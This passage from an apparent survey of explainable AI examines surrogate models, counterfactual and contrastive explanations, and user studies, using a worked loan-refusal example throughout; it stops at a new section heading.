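Fleisher's reply succeeds against the argument as he states it. The refused applicant can learn from g, a formula the lender doesn't use, that she would have got the loan with one fewer missed payment, which is both true and useful. But showing that surrogates can provide understanding doesn't show that they usually do. Fleisher concedes that LIME and SHAP often disagree about which features mattered, and that successful uses may still be rare.

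### Where the comparison with science breaks down

Scientists know where the ideal gas law fails. It works well at low pressure and high temperature, but for gases under high pressure they use other equations, such as the van der Waals equation. They also know why the law works, because they can add terms for the interactions between molecules and see that these terms contribute almost nothing in ordinary conditions.

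People who use LIME seldom get this kind of information. Brent Mittelstadt, Chris Russell and Sandra Wachter wrote in 2019 that XAI researchers generally avoided testing approximations and working out where they held. Fleisher points out that LIME warns users when it can't find a reasonably faithful surrogate. But a good fit among nearby samples doesn't show how far the fit extends. The loan surrogate is never off by more than two points on its own samples, yet it is off by 20 for the applicant with a debt of 20 and a clean record.

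Everyone who applies the gas law to the same gas also gets the same answer. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) lists instability among the causes of bad explanations, because XAI methods can produce different explanations for the same data and model. In the loan example, LIME would have kept income and dropped debt from the two-feature letter if it had used equally weighted samples that varied income by 20 in either direction. The applicant would have received different reasons for the same decision because of a setting she never sees.

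Flagging is the weakest part of the comparison. It works in biology because no competent reader believes there are infinitely many bats, so readers take the assumption as a signal. Someone who gets a bar chart with no bar for income has no reason to suspect a deliberate falsehood. She will probably conclude, wrongly, that her income made no difference.

In *SIDEs*, Sullivan (2024) agrees with Fleisher that falsehood alone doesn't discredit an explanation, but she wants a way to tell a successful idealization from a deceptive one. She compares the gas law with a model of nitrogen pollution that the Dutch health institute RIVM built in 2021. To save computation, the institute assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only five kilometres, but it let nitrogen from farms travel much further. As a result, the model overstated farms' share of the pollution and understated that of highways, and the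 institute later removed the assumption. Both models contain falsehoods, so something other than falsehood must explain why only the gas law succeeded.

Sullivan's framework has five parts. The last column below applies them to the loan example.

| Part | What it covers | A surrogate for the refused applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the idealization is for | To show her how to get approved |
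| Practice | The type of idealization and its justification | Keep what makes a difference and distort only the rest |
| Ideals | The values behind the practice | Simplicity, and changes she could realistically make |
| Rules | How to measure whether the surrogate meets the ideals | At most three features, with an error of at most two points for those changes |
| User-facing explanation | How the result reaches the reader | A letter listing the changes |

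Sullivan takes the practice in the second row from Strevens's account of the gas law. Fleisher had argued that feature attribution methods fit this kind of idealization. Sullivan applies the same standard and concludes that counterfactual explanations and the leading attribution methods often fail it. Her analysis is qualitative, so it doesn't show how often they fail in practice.

Whether the loan surrogate is adequate depends on its purpose. For an applicant who is thinking of changing only one thing, it is as good as the lender's formula, because the missing product term makes no difference to her. It is inadequate for a developer looking for faults in the model, because without that term it hides the fault that lets debt-free people miss payments without penalty. The two-feature letter is inadequate even for the applicant, because it omits income, which does make a difference to her.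 As with the Dutch model, the distortion misidentifies the cause.

A single score for faithfulness can't distinguish these cases. Sullivan mentions a test in which the best attribution method agreed with the black box only about 85% of the time. The other 15% might be cases nobody cares about, or they might include most of the people who want an explanation. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) similarly treats the idea of an explanation without a purpose as the field's most important misconception. Researchers can evaluate an explanation method objectively only if they first decide what it is for.

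People can also design explanations to mislead. Dylan Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that someone who controls a model can make LIME and SHAP hide the feature that matters most. In *When Explanations Deceive*, Tekkesinoglu (2026) distinguishes intentional from unintentional deception. Technical limitations, people's biases and an organization's priorities can all contribute to the unintentional kind. A loan applicant can't tell the two apart from the explanation alone, because a lender that left out income to save space would send her the same letter as one that left it out to avoid complaints about its income requirement.

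### Whether surrogates should resemble scientific models

Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter noticed before Fleisher did that surrogates resemble scientific models, and they counted this against surrogates. They think XAI should not concentrate on such approximations, because these differ greatly from the explanations that philosophers and psychologists study and that people give one another. Páez takes the opposite view. He thinks nobody can give a true causal explanation of a black-box decision, so XAI should use whatever else provides objective understanding, and scientific models have long done that.

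However, they agree that a reader needs to know a model's limitations. Páez quotes Mittelstadt and colleagues' warning that someone who doesn't know the limitations of a local approximation will find it incomprehensible at best and misleading at worst. His own first requirement is that a surrogate be as faithful as possible and "absolutely transparent" about its limitations. Much of the disagreement may be about who the reader is. A loan officer who uses the same surrogate every week can learn where it fails, as a chemist does with the gas law. An applicant who reads one letter can't, so the critics are probably right that an answer to her question would help her more than a small scientific model.

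Páez also wants surrogates to be comprehensible, and this can conflict with accuracy. According to *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), explanations that satisfy only one of these demands are either faithful but unusable, or easy to follow but only loosely connected to what the model did. Format makes some difference to comprehensibility. In a 2011 experiment on credit scoring that Páez reports, people using decision tables were more accurate, faster and more confident than people using decision trees or written rules. But the participants were 51 graduate business students, and the materials were extremely simple, so the result may not apply to ordinary borrowers.

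In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* (2024), Páez compares surrogate models, such as short rule lists and small decision trees, to the toy models of science, which are extremely simple and highly idealized. These surrogates can show a non-expert which features matter most and how they affect the output. They differ from scientific toy models in that they represent another model rather than something in the world.

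This difference makes surrogates easier to check. A lender can run a million invented applicants through its model overnight and compare each score with the surrogate's, whereas scientists cannot rerun evolution with a different population of bats. Designers therefore have less excuse than scientists for not knowing where their models fail. But even a surrogate that matches the lender's model perfectly can give a false picture of borrowers, because the lender's model may be wrong about who repays.

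### Learning about the world from an opaque model

Scientists who use machine learning are often more interested in the world than in the model. A pathologist, for instance, wants to know about tumours, and a network that recognizes them may rely on a feature she has missed. Some philosophers worry that scientists who rely on opaque models give up understanding for better predictions. In *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, Crook and Kästner deny that neuroscience faces any fundamental trade-off of this kind.

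Sullivan (2022) argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that link uncertainty, a lack of scientific evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon, limits how much scientists can understand with the model, while its complexity and opacity do not. One of her examples is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which even mild preferences about neighbours lead to divided neighbourhoods. Researchers don't need to know how the model was programmed, but unless they have evidence about why people actually move house, it shows them only how segregation could arise, not why it occurs in real cities.

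Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, agree that the evidence is necessary but doubt that it is enough. Their example is AlphaFold2, a neural network that predicts protein structures. It was trained on about 170,000 known structures and is very accurate, so it has a strong link to the evidence. But it doesn't provide a mechanism that explains why proteins fold as they do. Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart similarly accept Sullivan's argument for a weak kind of understanding but reject it for understanding why something happens.

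Boge and Mosig think XAI can help fill this gap if researchers use it to find out what a model has learned. They may be able to do this without knowing how the model works. For example, particle physicists trained a network to pick out the events they were looking for from background data. The network's performance hardly improved when they added quantities calculated from physical laws, but it collapsed when they removed the information about those quantities from the data. The network had evidently learned to use the quantities on its own, though the experiments did not show how.

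An XAI output of this kind suggests a hypothesis, and Boge and Mosig insist that researchers then test it on new evidence. They use the history of scurvy to show the danger of skipping this step. The British navy began issuing lemons to all its sailors in 1797, but the remedy kept failing for more than a century because people boiled the juice, stored it in copper or replaced the lemons with West Indian limes. Nobody knew that these changes mattered until researchers identified vitamin C. The hypothesis that citrus juice cures scurvy fitted the early evidence, but it would have failed a test with boiled juice.

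A good test of a hypothesis has to distinguish it from rival explanations. One team trained a network to recognize images of tumours and found that certain regions of each image influenced its output most. The obvious hypothesis was that these regions contained cancerous cells, but the network might have been responding to bright pixels. Since looking at the same image again wouldn't settle this, the team compared the regions with tumours that pathologists' stains revealed in the tissue. The results were consistent with the hypothesis that the regions contained cancerous cells. Boge and Mosig acknowledge that this taught the researchers about the network but nothing new about cancer.

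*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) describes a study in which researchers trained networks to recognize type 2 diabetes in slices of pancreas and used attribution methods to see what the networks relied on. Most accounts of the disease centre on beta cells, which make insulin, but the best network relied instead on two other cell types and on nerve tissue. The explanations also drew the researchers' attention to fat cells, so they measured how far these were from the islets, the clusters of hormone-producing cells. After allowing for age, sex and body mass, they found that fat cells were significantly closer to the islets in people with diabetes. This doesn't prove that the fat cells do any harm, but biologists can test that without referring to the network.

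Oh calls the principle behind such work bounded factivity, meaning that an explanation need only be true within limits that its users state openly. He admits he has no way to measure whether the limits are good enough. He also replies to Rudin that an interpretable model simplifies the world just as a surrogate simplifies a black box, so neither is perfectly faithful to its target. The reply holds for a biologist, who can check either kind of model against the tissue. It doesn't hold for the refused applicant, because she is asking how the lender's model scored her, which a surrogate can get wrong but the lender's own formula can't.

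### Design rules for surrogates

Designers should report the range in which a surrogate holds and the size of its error there. This is easy for the loan surrogate, because its error is (D − 10)(2 − M). For anyone with a debt between 8 and 12 and one to three missed payments, the surrogate is within two points of the lender's score, whatever the person's income. If the surrogate gives 12 or more, the lender will approve, and if it gives less than 8, the lender will refuse. For scores in between, the lender could decide either way. With a real network there is no formula for the error, so the designer has to draw fresh samples from the whole range and report the largest error found.

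The range tested is useful only if it covers what the reader might do. If the applicant could plausibly earn 10 more, samples that vary her income by 2 don't help her, and the designer should either widen the range or tell her that larger changes were not tested. When a short explanation leaves out a feature, it should include a note that the feature had little effect within the range tested. Otherwise readers will assume that the feature never matters.

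The lender can also check any specific advice before sending it by running its own model on the altered application. For example, it can check whether one fewer missed payment would have meant approval. An online tool should do the same whenever someone asks about a particular change, and use the surrogate only to show the general pattern. It would then have shown the applicant with an income of 33, a debt of 8 and one missed payment that she was still a point short.

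## Counterfactual explanations and the theory behind them

A counterfactual explanation leaves out most of the model. A refused loan applicant may learn that she would have got the loan with one missed payment instead of two, without learning the lender's formula. A theory of explanation from the philosophy of science gives some reason to think that such a statement can explain her refusal, but it also shows how much the statement leaves out.

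### Explaining by answering "what if" questions

The philosopher James Woodward holds that explaining an outcome means showing how it would change if the things it depends on were different. Woodward (1997) describes this as tracing patterns of counterfactual dependence, and philosophers call the approach interventionism. It implies that a person understands why something happened to the extent that she can answer "what if things had been different?" questions about it.

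Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, set out what an explanation contains. It needs the actual values of some variables and a generalization that connects those variables to the outcome, and the outcome has to follow from the two together. For the refused applicant, an explanation would look like this:

- Her income is 40, her debt is 10, and she has missed two payments.
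- s = I − 2D − D·M
- Therefore her score is 0.

The values have to be at least approximately true, and the generalization has to keep holding under some interventions that change the outcome. An intervention changes a variable in a way that affects the outcome only through that variable. If a gardener waters a plant with a hose so powerful that it damages the plant, you can't tell from the plant's height what the extra water did. Typing a debt of 7.5 into the lender's form instead of 10 meets this condition, and the formula correctly predicts that the score rises to 10.

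The generalization doesn't have to be a law of nature, and it can have exceptions. Hitchcock and Woodward give the example of a rough formula for how the height of a particular plant depends on water and fertilizer. But a correlation alone isn't enough. Suppose the lender refuses most applicants who own two cars, because they tend to owe more. If the applicant gave away a car and her debt stayed the same, her score would stay the same too, so the pattern doesn't explain her refusal.

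Buijsman (2022), in *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI*, adapts this definition to opaque models. Explaining why a model b gave a certain output for an input X₁ requires a generalization G that agrees with b, within a chosen margin of error, for both X₁ and at least one other input X₂ that gets a different output. This requirement is easy to meet. The local surrogate I − 4D − 10M + 20 meets it, and so can a generalization found by experimenting with inputs, a method Páez thought could yield only weak generalizations. For an interventionist, a correct account of how outputs depend on inputs already explains something, regardless of the model's internal workings.

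### Searching for the closest counterfactual

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, look for explanations that lenders and others could give without describing how their models work. They start from an idea in the theory of knowledge. Some philosophers think that a person knows something only if she would not have believed it had it been false. Wachter and colleagues turn this into the claim that a fact explains why someone holds a belief if she would have given up the belief had the fact been different. They treat a model's output like a belief, so the facts that would have changed the output explain it.

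They find such facts by searching for the input x′ that minimizes

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the actual input, x′ is the altered one, f is the trained model, and y′ is the output the person wanted. The squared term measures how far the model's output for x′ is from y′, d measures how far x′ is from x, and λ sets how much the first matters compared with the second. The search repeats with increasing values of λ until f(x′) is close enough to y′. The calculation is much the same as in training a model, except that it adjusts the input instead of the model.

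For d, Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the changes to all the features, after dividing each change by the feature's typical spread:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k. If five applicants have incomes of 25, 30, 40, 55 and 90, the median income is 40. The distances from it are 15, 10, 0, 15 and 50, and their median is 15, so MADₖ is 15. One very rich applicant would hardly change this figure but would greatly increase the standard deviation.

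Suppose the typical spreads are 15 for income, 5 for debt and 1 for missed payments. f is the lender's model, and y′ is the score needed for approval, which is 10. Each change below brings the applicant's score to exactly 10, and the last column shows what happens if the spread of incomes is 25 instead.

| Change | Distance with an income spread of 15 | Distance with an income spread of 25 |
|---|---|---|
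| Income from 40 to 50 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Debt from 10 to 7.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Missed payments from 2 to 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Income to 42 and debt to 8 | 0.53 | 0.48 |

With the first set of spreads, the closest counterfactual is the one about debt. With the second, it is the one about income.

The search approaches a debt of 7.5 gradually. With an income spread of 15 and λ at 0.01, the best compromise is a debt of 8.125, which gives a score of 7.5 and another refusal. With λ at 1, the score is 9.975, and it gets closer to 10 as λ grows.

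The form of the distance matters as well as the spreads. Adding the scaled changes without squaring them, as this formula does, tends to favour altering a single feature, which keeps the explanation short. If the formula squared each scaled change before adding, the mixed change in the last row would have a smaller distance than the change in debt (0.18 compared with 0.25).

Wachter and colleagues saw larger effects when they trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. They asked what would have given each student an average predicted grade. One student had a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. With squared distances and no adjustment for spread, the closest counterfactual gave her a grade average of 8.4, about twice the usual maximum. For the same student and network, the distance above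 left her grade average unchanged and raised her exam score to 34.9.

### What theory says about closeness

Wachter and colleagues use the phrase "closest possible world", which is associated with the philosopher David Lewis. Lewis used similarity between possible worlds to decide whether a counterfactual is true. To judge whether a match would have lit if someone had struck it, he considers the worlds most like ours in which someone strikes it. The lender can find out what its model would do with a debt of 7.5 by running the model, without comparing worlds. Wachter and colleagues instead use distance in their optimization to select which of many true counterfactuals the applicant receives.

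Interventionism doesn't help with that selection. Hitchcock and Woodward explicitly reject Lewis's measure of similarity and treat counterfactuals as descriptions of ideal experiments. An experiment that changes the applicant's income to 50 is as good as one that changes her debt to 7.5, and the lender's formula is right about both. Wachter and colleagues also leave the question open. They note that philosophers have long disagreed about such measures, and they often prefer to give people several different counterfactuals.

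This is probably the right conclusion, because typical spread is a poor guide to what a person should do. It reflects how much other applicants vary rather than how hard a change would be for the person making it. If the lender opened a branch in a richer city and the spread of incomes rose from 15 to 25, the refused applicant's closest counterfactual would switch from debt to income, though neither she nor the model had changed. With 3 in savings, she could pay off 2.5 of her debt right away, while a 25% rise in income might take years. The lender could build a distance around her own circumstances, but it would have to ask her about them first, and sending her all three single changes is much simpler.

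A close counterfactual can also be useless. Computer scientists can make a classifier mislabel a photograph by altering it too slightly for anyone to notice, and Wachter and colleagues point out that finding such an alteration is the same problem as finding a close counterfactual. Because these altered images seem to lie just outside the range of real photographs, the researchers recommend that a counterfactual describe a case that is possible as well as close. Meeting both conditions isn't always enough. Buijsman mentions a classifier that labelled a dragonfly on a yellow shovel as a banana, but labelled it correctly when the shovel was red or blue. "If the shovel had been red, the label would have been right" is true, close and possible, but it doesn't help a user much unless she also knows when the classifier mistakes yellow things for bananas.

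### Explanatory depth

Buijsman thinks a counterfactual explains something only if it suggests a reasonable generalization. He imagines someone asking why a baseball broke a window. "It wouldn't have broken if the ball had been slower" is a decent answer, because anyone can infer that the window breaks when the ball exceeds a certain speed. "It wouldn't have broken if the Earth had been much heavier" is also true, since the ball would have dropped to the ground before reaching the window. But it is a poor answer for anyone who can't work out that gravity is the reason.

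Wachter and colleagues' definition of an explanation contains no generalization, so the reader has to supply one. If the applicant learns that she would have been approved with one missed payment instead of two, she may infer that the lender accepts one missed payment but never two, even though it would approve her brother, who has missed five.

Adding more counterfactuals doesn't solve this by itself. Hitchcock and Woodward invent a version of Galileo's law of falling bodies with extra terms that cancel out only at a few chosen heights, so it gives the right falling time at those heights and the wrong time in between. They deny that this formula explains anything, and require an explanatory relationship to hold throughout some range around the actual values. A few separate counterfactuals are as consistent with a formula of this kind as with the lender's.

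Explanatory generalizations vary in depth. According to Hitchcock and Woodward, an explanation is deeper if its generalization holds under a wider range of interventions. The following three generalizations all explain why an income of 40 was too low.

| Income the applicant needs | When it holds |
|---|---|
| 50 | Her debt is 10 and she has missed two payments |
| 30 + 10M | Her debt is 10 |
| 10 + 2D + D·M | Always |

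The second generalization is the rule she worked out on the lender's online form. It fails for her brother because it treats debt as a fixed background condition. The third turns debt into a variable. Hitchcock and Woodward call this kind of change perhaps the most fundamental way of deepening an explanation. Similarly, Galileo's law works for objects dropped near the Earth's surface, while Newton's laws include the planet's mass and radius and so also work on Mars.

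Depth in this sense concerns what would happen to the same object if its properties were different. Hitchcock and Woodward criticize earlier theories for looking instead at how many other objects a generalization covers. The distinction hardly matters for a model like the lender's, because the applicant would get the same score as her brother if she had his income, debt and payment record.

Hitchcock and Woodward also value knowledge of inner workings, because it lets an explanation hold under more conditions. They expect a theory of how plants grow to provide deeper explanations than the formula about water and fertilizer, since the theory should still hold where the formula breaks down. The lender's model is itself the formula, so knowing its inner workings would not extend the explanation to any further conditions.

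Buijsman applies the idea to XAI, arguing that an explanation is better if its generalization is more accurate, covers more cases or uses more abstract variables. For example, a rule about snow would presumably be deeper than a rule about thousands of white pixels. He cites some evidence that people need generalizations. Van der Waa and colleagues (2021) tested explanations of a system that recommended insulin doses. People who saw two contrasting cases for each decision did no better than people with no explanation at identifying the decisive factor or predicting what the system would recommend. People who received a rule were better at identifying the factor but no better at predicting the recommendation. Van der Waa and colleagues suspected that their rules were too narrow, since each applied to only one decision.

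The requirements can conflict. Hitchcock and Woodward observe that in biology and the social sciences, rough rules drawn directly from data are often more accurate than deeper theories for the cases they cover. Depth also measures how many questions an explanation could answer, but the applicant may only want to know how much debt to pay off, and the formula answers many questions besides that one.

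### Changing the input and changing the world

When Buijsman speaks of causes, he means the model's inputs. Suppose a program calculates the height of a flagpole from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun. The length of the shadow explains why the program gave the height it did, even though in the world the pole determines the length of the shadow. Similarly, an explanation of the lender's score is about the model, not about what makes people repay.

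Wachter and colleagues change some inputs and hold all the others constant, as though the features had no influence on one another. They give two main reasons. The first is that an accurate causal model of how features such as age and body weight affect each other is very hard to build and even harder to explain to the public. The second is that they want people to be able to check their records for mistakes. The assumption is sensible for this purpose, because if one of the applicant's missed payments is a clerical error, correcting it changes only that entry.

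If she wants to act on the explanation, the assumption is riskier. Suppose she hears that an income of 50 would have been enough, takes a second job that brings her income to 50, and borrows 2 for a car to commute. Her debt is now 12 and her score is 50 − 24 − 24 = 2, so the lender refuses her again. The counterfactual was true of the model, but taking the job was not a clean intervention on her income because it also lowered her score by raising her debt.

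Time can have the same effect. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2026) describes a 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account whose bank tells her she needs $14,000. She plans to earn more and save $5,000 a year. In two years she will have the money, but she will also be 34 with a higher income, and the bank's model uses both age and income. The explanation does not guarantee that $14,000 will still be enough by then.

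Counterfactual explanations are also easy to confuse with contrastive ones, which answer "why this rather than that?" The applicant might ask why the lender refused her but approved a colleague with the same income and debt. A good contrastive answer is that she has missed two payments and he hasn't missed any. This identifies the difference between the two cases, but it doesn't tell her that she would have been approved with one fewer missed payment. Conversely, "with an income of 45 you would still have been refused" answers a "what if" question without explaining any contrast. The next section discusses which alternative, or foil, people have in mind and which causes they then select.

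### What people change when they imagine alternatives

People spontaneously imagine alternatives to events, especially when something goes badly or unexpectedly. Designers often infer from this that counterfactual explanations must be easy to understand. Psychologists, including Ruth Byrne, have found that people are selective about what they change. *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022) summarizes the research as showing that people tend to alter events that were recent, exceptional or under somebody's control. They seldom alter continuous quantities such as time or speed when they imagine how an accident might have been avoided.

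The refused applicant would therefore probably think first of her latest missed payment, while the optimization with an income spread of 15 would produce a counterfactual about her debt. It isn't obvious that designers should imitate people here. A counterfactual she could have thought of herself may be easy to accept, but the one about debt gives her an option she might have overlooked.

Counterfactuals also take more effort to understand than they seem to, because a person has to keep in mind both what happened and what might have happened. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, cite eye-tracking experiments in which people looked at several pictures when they heard a counterfactual but only one when they heard a causal statement. The extra possibility might help people reason about a decision, or it might make the explanation harder to follow.

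### Experiments on accuracy and satisfaction

Warren and colleagues tested this with 127 people and an invented app that judged whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving, based on units drunk, body weight, drinking time, gender, and whether the person's stomach was full. Each participant predicted the app's answer for 40 people, seeing the correct answer after each one, and then for 40 more without feedback. During the first 40, one group saw counterfactual explanations, for instance that John would have been under the limit with 3 units instead of 4. A second group saw causal ones, such as "John is over the limit because he drank 4 units". A control group saw only the result. Afterwards, everyone rated the explanations and their trust in the app.

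| Group | Correct predictions | Satisfaction score | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Control | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

People given counterfactual explanations made significantly more correct predictions than people given no explanation, but the difference was only about four answers out of 80. The causal group's accuracy did not differ significantly from that of either other group. People were much more satisfied with counterfactual explanations than with causal ones, and trusted the app more, even though their predictions were about equally accurate with either. A designer who relied on the satisfaction and trust ratings would have concluded that causal explanations were worse than none.

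The participants were also more accurate about the categorical features, gender and stomach fullness, than about units, weight and drinking time. They improved between the two halves of the experiment only on the categorical features. This happened in all three groups, so the explanations did not cause it. The number of possible values may matter more than the kind of feature, since gender and stomach fullness had two values each and drinking time had 60. Either way, counterfactual algorithms usually treat all features alike. "One missed payment instead of two" may well be easier to learn from than "a debt of 7.5 instead of 10", but no distance measure in the loan example takes that into account.

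Celar and Byrne (2023) compared the same two kinds of explanation in a familiar domain, drinking and driving, and an unfamiliar one, chemical safety. People again preferred counterfactual explanations but did not predict the system any better with them. However, when people made their own decisions, such as whether to drive, counterfactual explanations brought those decisions closer to the system's recommendations than causal ones did. People did better in the familiar domain when the system was right but worse when it was wrong, perhaps because its wrong answers clashed with what they already knew.

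Kuhl and colleagues tested whether people learn more from plausible counterfactuals than from the closest ones. They used a game called Alien Zoo, in which players fed a pack of aliens on five kinds of plant and tried to make the pack grow. Players did not know beforehand what the aliens ate. The pack's growth depended on the amount of the second plant, but only if the player had also chosen suitable amounts of the fourth or fifth. The game lasted 12 rounds, and after every second round the players learned which choices would have produced better results. Half saw the closest counterfactual, while the rest saw only counterfactuals that appeared in the model's training data, which is one way to ensure they are plausible.

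Kuhl and colleagues expected the plausible counterfactuals to help more, but the group with the closest counterfactuals ended up with larger packs. They recruited 100 people and analysed data from 74, after excluding those who had rushed or not paid attention. The groups differed significantly only in the last two rounds, so this is evidence about a fairly short stretch of learning. Both groups found the explanations equally useful, so their ratings did not reflect the difference in performance. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the ratings differed but the accuracy of the two explanation groups did not.

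The players who saw the closest counterfactuals played better, but when Kuhl and colleagues asked them which plants mattered, they did no better than chance. They could identify plants that didn't matter. In the terms of Buschmeier and colleagues, these players had gained some enabledness without much comprehension. Kuhl and colleagues suggest several possible reasons why closeness helped, including that players had fewer differences to track and that a near miss motivated them. Interventionism suggests another reason, that a small change to a player's own last choice is more like a controlled experiment. The result may not carry over to lending, because borrowers can recognize an unrealistic counterfactual, such as one in which they are younger, whereas players couldn't tell which alien diets were realistic.

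Sometimes a user cannot change any of the relevant conditions. *From Facts to Foils* (2025), which compares causal and counterfactual explanations in automated homes and offices, includes one such scene, in which the two explanations differed only in their wording.

### Ranges instead of single points

The closest counterfactual is fragile because it changes the applicant's situation only just enough to succeed. With a debt of 7.5 and an income of 40, the applicant scores exactly 10. If her income slips to 39 before she reapplies, she scores 9 and the lender refuses her again.

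Günther and colleagues say that people who receive a counterfactual tend to assume that doing more than it suggests will also work, that small changes in other features won't spoil it, and that similar people would get similar advice. The first assumption is true of the lender's formula, because paying off more debt never lowers the score. The second is false for a debt of 7.5, as the drop in income shows. With a more complicated model, even the first can fail, and the applicant has no way to tell.

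They therefore want the provider to attach an explanation card that states when the advice holds. In their example, a decision tree trained on German credit data refuses an applicant who has no savings. The card advises saving 100 marks and adds that the advice holds for any larger amount, as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account. Few people would have guessed that opening one could lead to a refusal. The card also warns that a new job or another dependant may change the decision.

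For the refused applicant, a card could give the rule that any income of at least 38 is enough if her debt is no more than 7 and she has missed no more than two payments. She would have to pay off 0.5 more debt than the closest counterfactual requires, but her income could then fall by up to 2 and she would still get the loan. The rule is also a generalization, so it satisfies Buijsman's condition, and it is deeper than the closest counterfactual because it holds under more interventions.

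Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, tested whether adding ranges to counterfactual explanations helps people. They randomly assigned 236 participants to see no explanation, feature importance scores, a single counterfactual or a counterfactual with ranges. The participants first estimated the true prices of houses using the AI's prediction and any explanation they were given. Only the group with ranges made significantly smaller errors than the control group. Later, when participants could estimate a price themselves or let the AI do it, this group chose the AI more often than the control group did. That difference disappeared when three of the ten facts about a house were hidden.

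Röber and colleagues conclude that ranges are better than the other explanations. Their results don't quite show this, since the three groups with explanations did not differ significantly from one another. The first task is also a doubtful measure of understanding, because people could improve their estimates just by staying closer to the AI's prediction. In a more direct test that came in between, participants had to predict the AI's estimates for new houses without seeing an explanation, and no group did significantly better than any other. This may be because a range only describes cases similar to one house, and the next house may lie well outside it. The applicant's card has the same limit, since she can't learn anything from it about her brother, whose five missed payments put him outside its range.

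## How people select and prefer explanations

A lender could give the refused applicant many true explanations of her refusal and has to choose one, as people do whenever they explain something to each other. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, drew on more than 250 publications from philosophy and the social sciences to find out how people choose. He thought most XAI researchers relied on their own intuitions about good explanations, and he highlighted four findings they had largely missed. People want to know why one thing happened rather than another. They pick one or two causes out of many. They find causes more satisfying than probabilities. Explaining is also social, so whether an explanation is good depends on who is asking.

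### Fact and foil

The philosopher Peter Lipton calls what happened the fact and the alternative that didn't happen the foil. Under his Difference Condition, to explain why P happened rather than Q, we must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case where Q didn't happen. Suppose the refused applicant, with her income of 40, debt of 10 and two missed payments, compares herself with two colleagues whom the lender approved.

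| Approved colleague | Income | Debt | Missed payments | Score | Why the lender refused her and not him |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 10 | 1 | 10 | She has missed one more payment |
| Second | 40 | 5 | 2 | 20 | She has more debt |

Both answers are correct, and they differ only because the two questions have different foils. "You have missed two payments" would be a bad answer to the question about the second colleague, because he has also missed two.

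The philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber distinguish three kinds of contrastive question. A person can ask why something has one property rather than another (refused rather than approved), why two things differ (such as two colleagues), or why one thing has changed over time. They also think some questions don't compare anything. For example, a curious developer who asks how a formula produced a score of 0 wants the whole calculation.

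A question that contrasts the present with the past can have more than one answer. Suppose that a year ago the applicant had the same income, a debt of 6 and one missed payment, so her score was 22. If her debt alone had risen to 10, her score would now be 10. If she had missed another payment but her debt had stayed the same, her score would be 16. The lender would have approved her in either case, but the two changes together brought her score down to 0. A letter that mentioned only the missed payment would be true but would leave out the rise in her debt.

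A program can find these answers by copying the foil's values into the applicant's record, one at a time and then in combination, and rerunning the model. This method closely follows Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of a cause, which Miller recommends to AI researchers. Informally, a set of facts caused an outcome if the facts were true, the outcome occurred, it would not have occurred if the facts had been different, and none of the facts is unnecessary.

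Hana Chockler and Halpern extended the definition to degrees of responsibility. A cause has responsibility 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before changing that cause would change the outcome. For example, a rejected applicant has an income of 40, a debt of 10 and three missed payments, while an approved applicant has an income of 50, the same debt and two missed payments. Either giving the rejected applicant the higher income or removing one missed payment raises his score only to 0, which is too low for approval. Making both changes raises it to 10, which is enough. His income and his missed payments therefore each have a responsibility of 1/2. In an experiment where teams won or lost by counting triangles, a version of this measure predicted how people divided responsibility better than a simple counterfactual test did.

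Experimental evidence supports the importance of contrast. Chin-Parker and Cantelon asked some people to describe robots and others to explain why the robots belonged to a category. The people describing the robots mentioned more features, while those explaining focused on features that set the category apart. Contrastive explanations are also often easier to produce than complete ones, because the explainer only has to know what differs between the two cases.

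According to Miller, though, most AI researchers who considered contrastive questions answered them with two complete explanations, leaving the reader to find the difference. Comparing the two can be very misleading. SHAP gave the refused applicant −30 for debt and −10 for missed payments, and from the same starting point it would give her second colleague −15 and −5. Comparing the two charts, she would conclude that missed payments account for 5 of the 20 points between them, although each of them has missed two.

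### Finding out which foil a person has in mind

People often ask "why?" and leave the foil for others to infer. Someone who asks why Elizabeth opened the door may want to know why she didn't leave it closed, why she didn't open the window instead, or why she didn't let Michael open it. Listeners can usually tell which from the tone and the situation. A program could treat "why P?" as "why P rather than not P?", but Lipton showed that a proper answer would then have to list all the causes of P.

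Miller suggests asking the person for the foil where possible, and otherwise inferring it, perhaps from gestures or gaze. Another option is to assume people are comparing their case with a normal one. For instance, a program that diagnoses glaucoma could compare the patient with typical people who don't have it.

Suppose the lender's typical approved applicant has an income of 45, a debt of 8 and no missed payments. The refused applicant would score 5 with that income, 8 with that debt and 20 with no missed payments, so the program would report her payment record as the reason. But if the lender instead compared her with an approved applicant who had an income of 55 and the same debt and payment record as hers, the reason would be her income.

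Whoever chooses the foil therefore has a lot of control over the reason, and a lender could choose one that avoids an embarrassing answer. Lipton requires the fact and the foil to have largely similar histories, which rules out comparing her with a debt-free millionaire but allows both comparisons above. Letting her choose the foil is safer. An online form could offer a typical approved applicant, her own record from last year, or a person whose details she types in. The lender could also learn from her choice, because people tend to pick a foil that points to the part of the model they don't understand.

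### Why people mention unusual causes

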